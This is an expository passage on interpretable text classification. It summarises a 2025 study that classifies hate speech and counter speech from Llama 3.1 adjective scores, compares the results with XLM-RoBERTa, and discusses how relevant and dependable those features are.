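A developer can build the classifier on readable features from the start instead of explaining an embedding-based score afterwards. The effect on accuracy varies. On SpaceOrigin, engineered features did better than embeddings for graphs but mostly worse for text.

A concept-bottleneck classifier turns a text into a list of named values and then classifies it from those values alone. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) built one for hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate). Social scientists chose a list of adjectives, such as "insulting", "sarcastic" and "conciliatory". For each text and adjective, the researchers asked the language model Llama 3.1 whether the adjective described the text, and recorded the probability that its answer began with "yes". A small network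 then adjusted the weight of each adjective to suit the text and predicted the label.

The table compares its macro F-measure with that of XLM-RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned language model that had the highest average in the study.

| Dataset | Adjectives | XLM-RoBERTa-large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermEval: offensive German posts | 78.1 | 78.6 | −0.5 |
| ELF22: open or covert trolling | 69.3 | 68.0 | +1.3 |
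| HS-CS: hate, counter speech or neutral | 58.1 | 57.2 | +0.9 |
| CONAN: seven kinds of reply to hate speech | 63.0 | 74.6 | −11.6 |
| TSNH: counter speech or not | 73.9 | 78.1 | −4.2 |
| Average | 68.5 | 71.3 | −2.8 |

The two gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the readable classifier was roughly as good on three of the five datasets. The big loss was on CONAN, where the labels include questions, humour and factual replies. Adjectives about tone may be the wrong features for that task, and a count of question marks might help more than an adjective like "conciliatory" does.

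Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also added the adjective scores to the smaller XLM-RoBERTa-base, which raised that model's average from 67.8 to 69.6. They conclude that the adjectives add complementary information. Some of the gain may have come from the size of Llama 3.1, which supplies the scores and is much larger than XLM-RoBERTa-base, regardless of what the scores are named after.

These feature names are less dependable than one like "number of capitals" because a language model produces the values. In one example, the comment to classify was a short insult, but the most relevant adjectives included "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which described the post it replied to. In a small test, 15 of the researchers' colleagues judged 42 percent of the adjectives listed for CONAN predictions relevant, 30 percent possibly relevant and 28 percent irrelevant. For replies labelled as questions,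 they judged only 25 percent relevant.

The listed adjectives are those with the highest values after the network's weighting, which shows what reaches its final layers but not whether each one counts for or against the label. To find out, an analyst can set "sexist" to 0 for a single comment, rerun the small network and see whether the label changes. This shows how the network used the value, but not why Llama 3.1 gave the comment a high score for "sexist".
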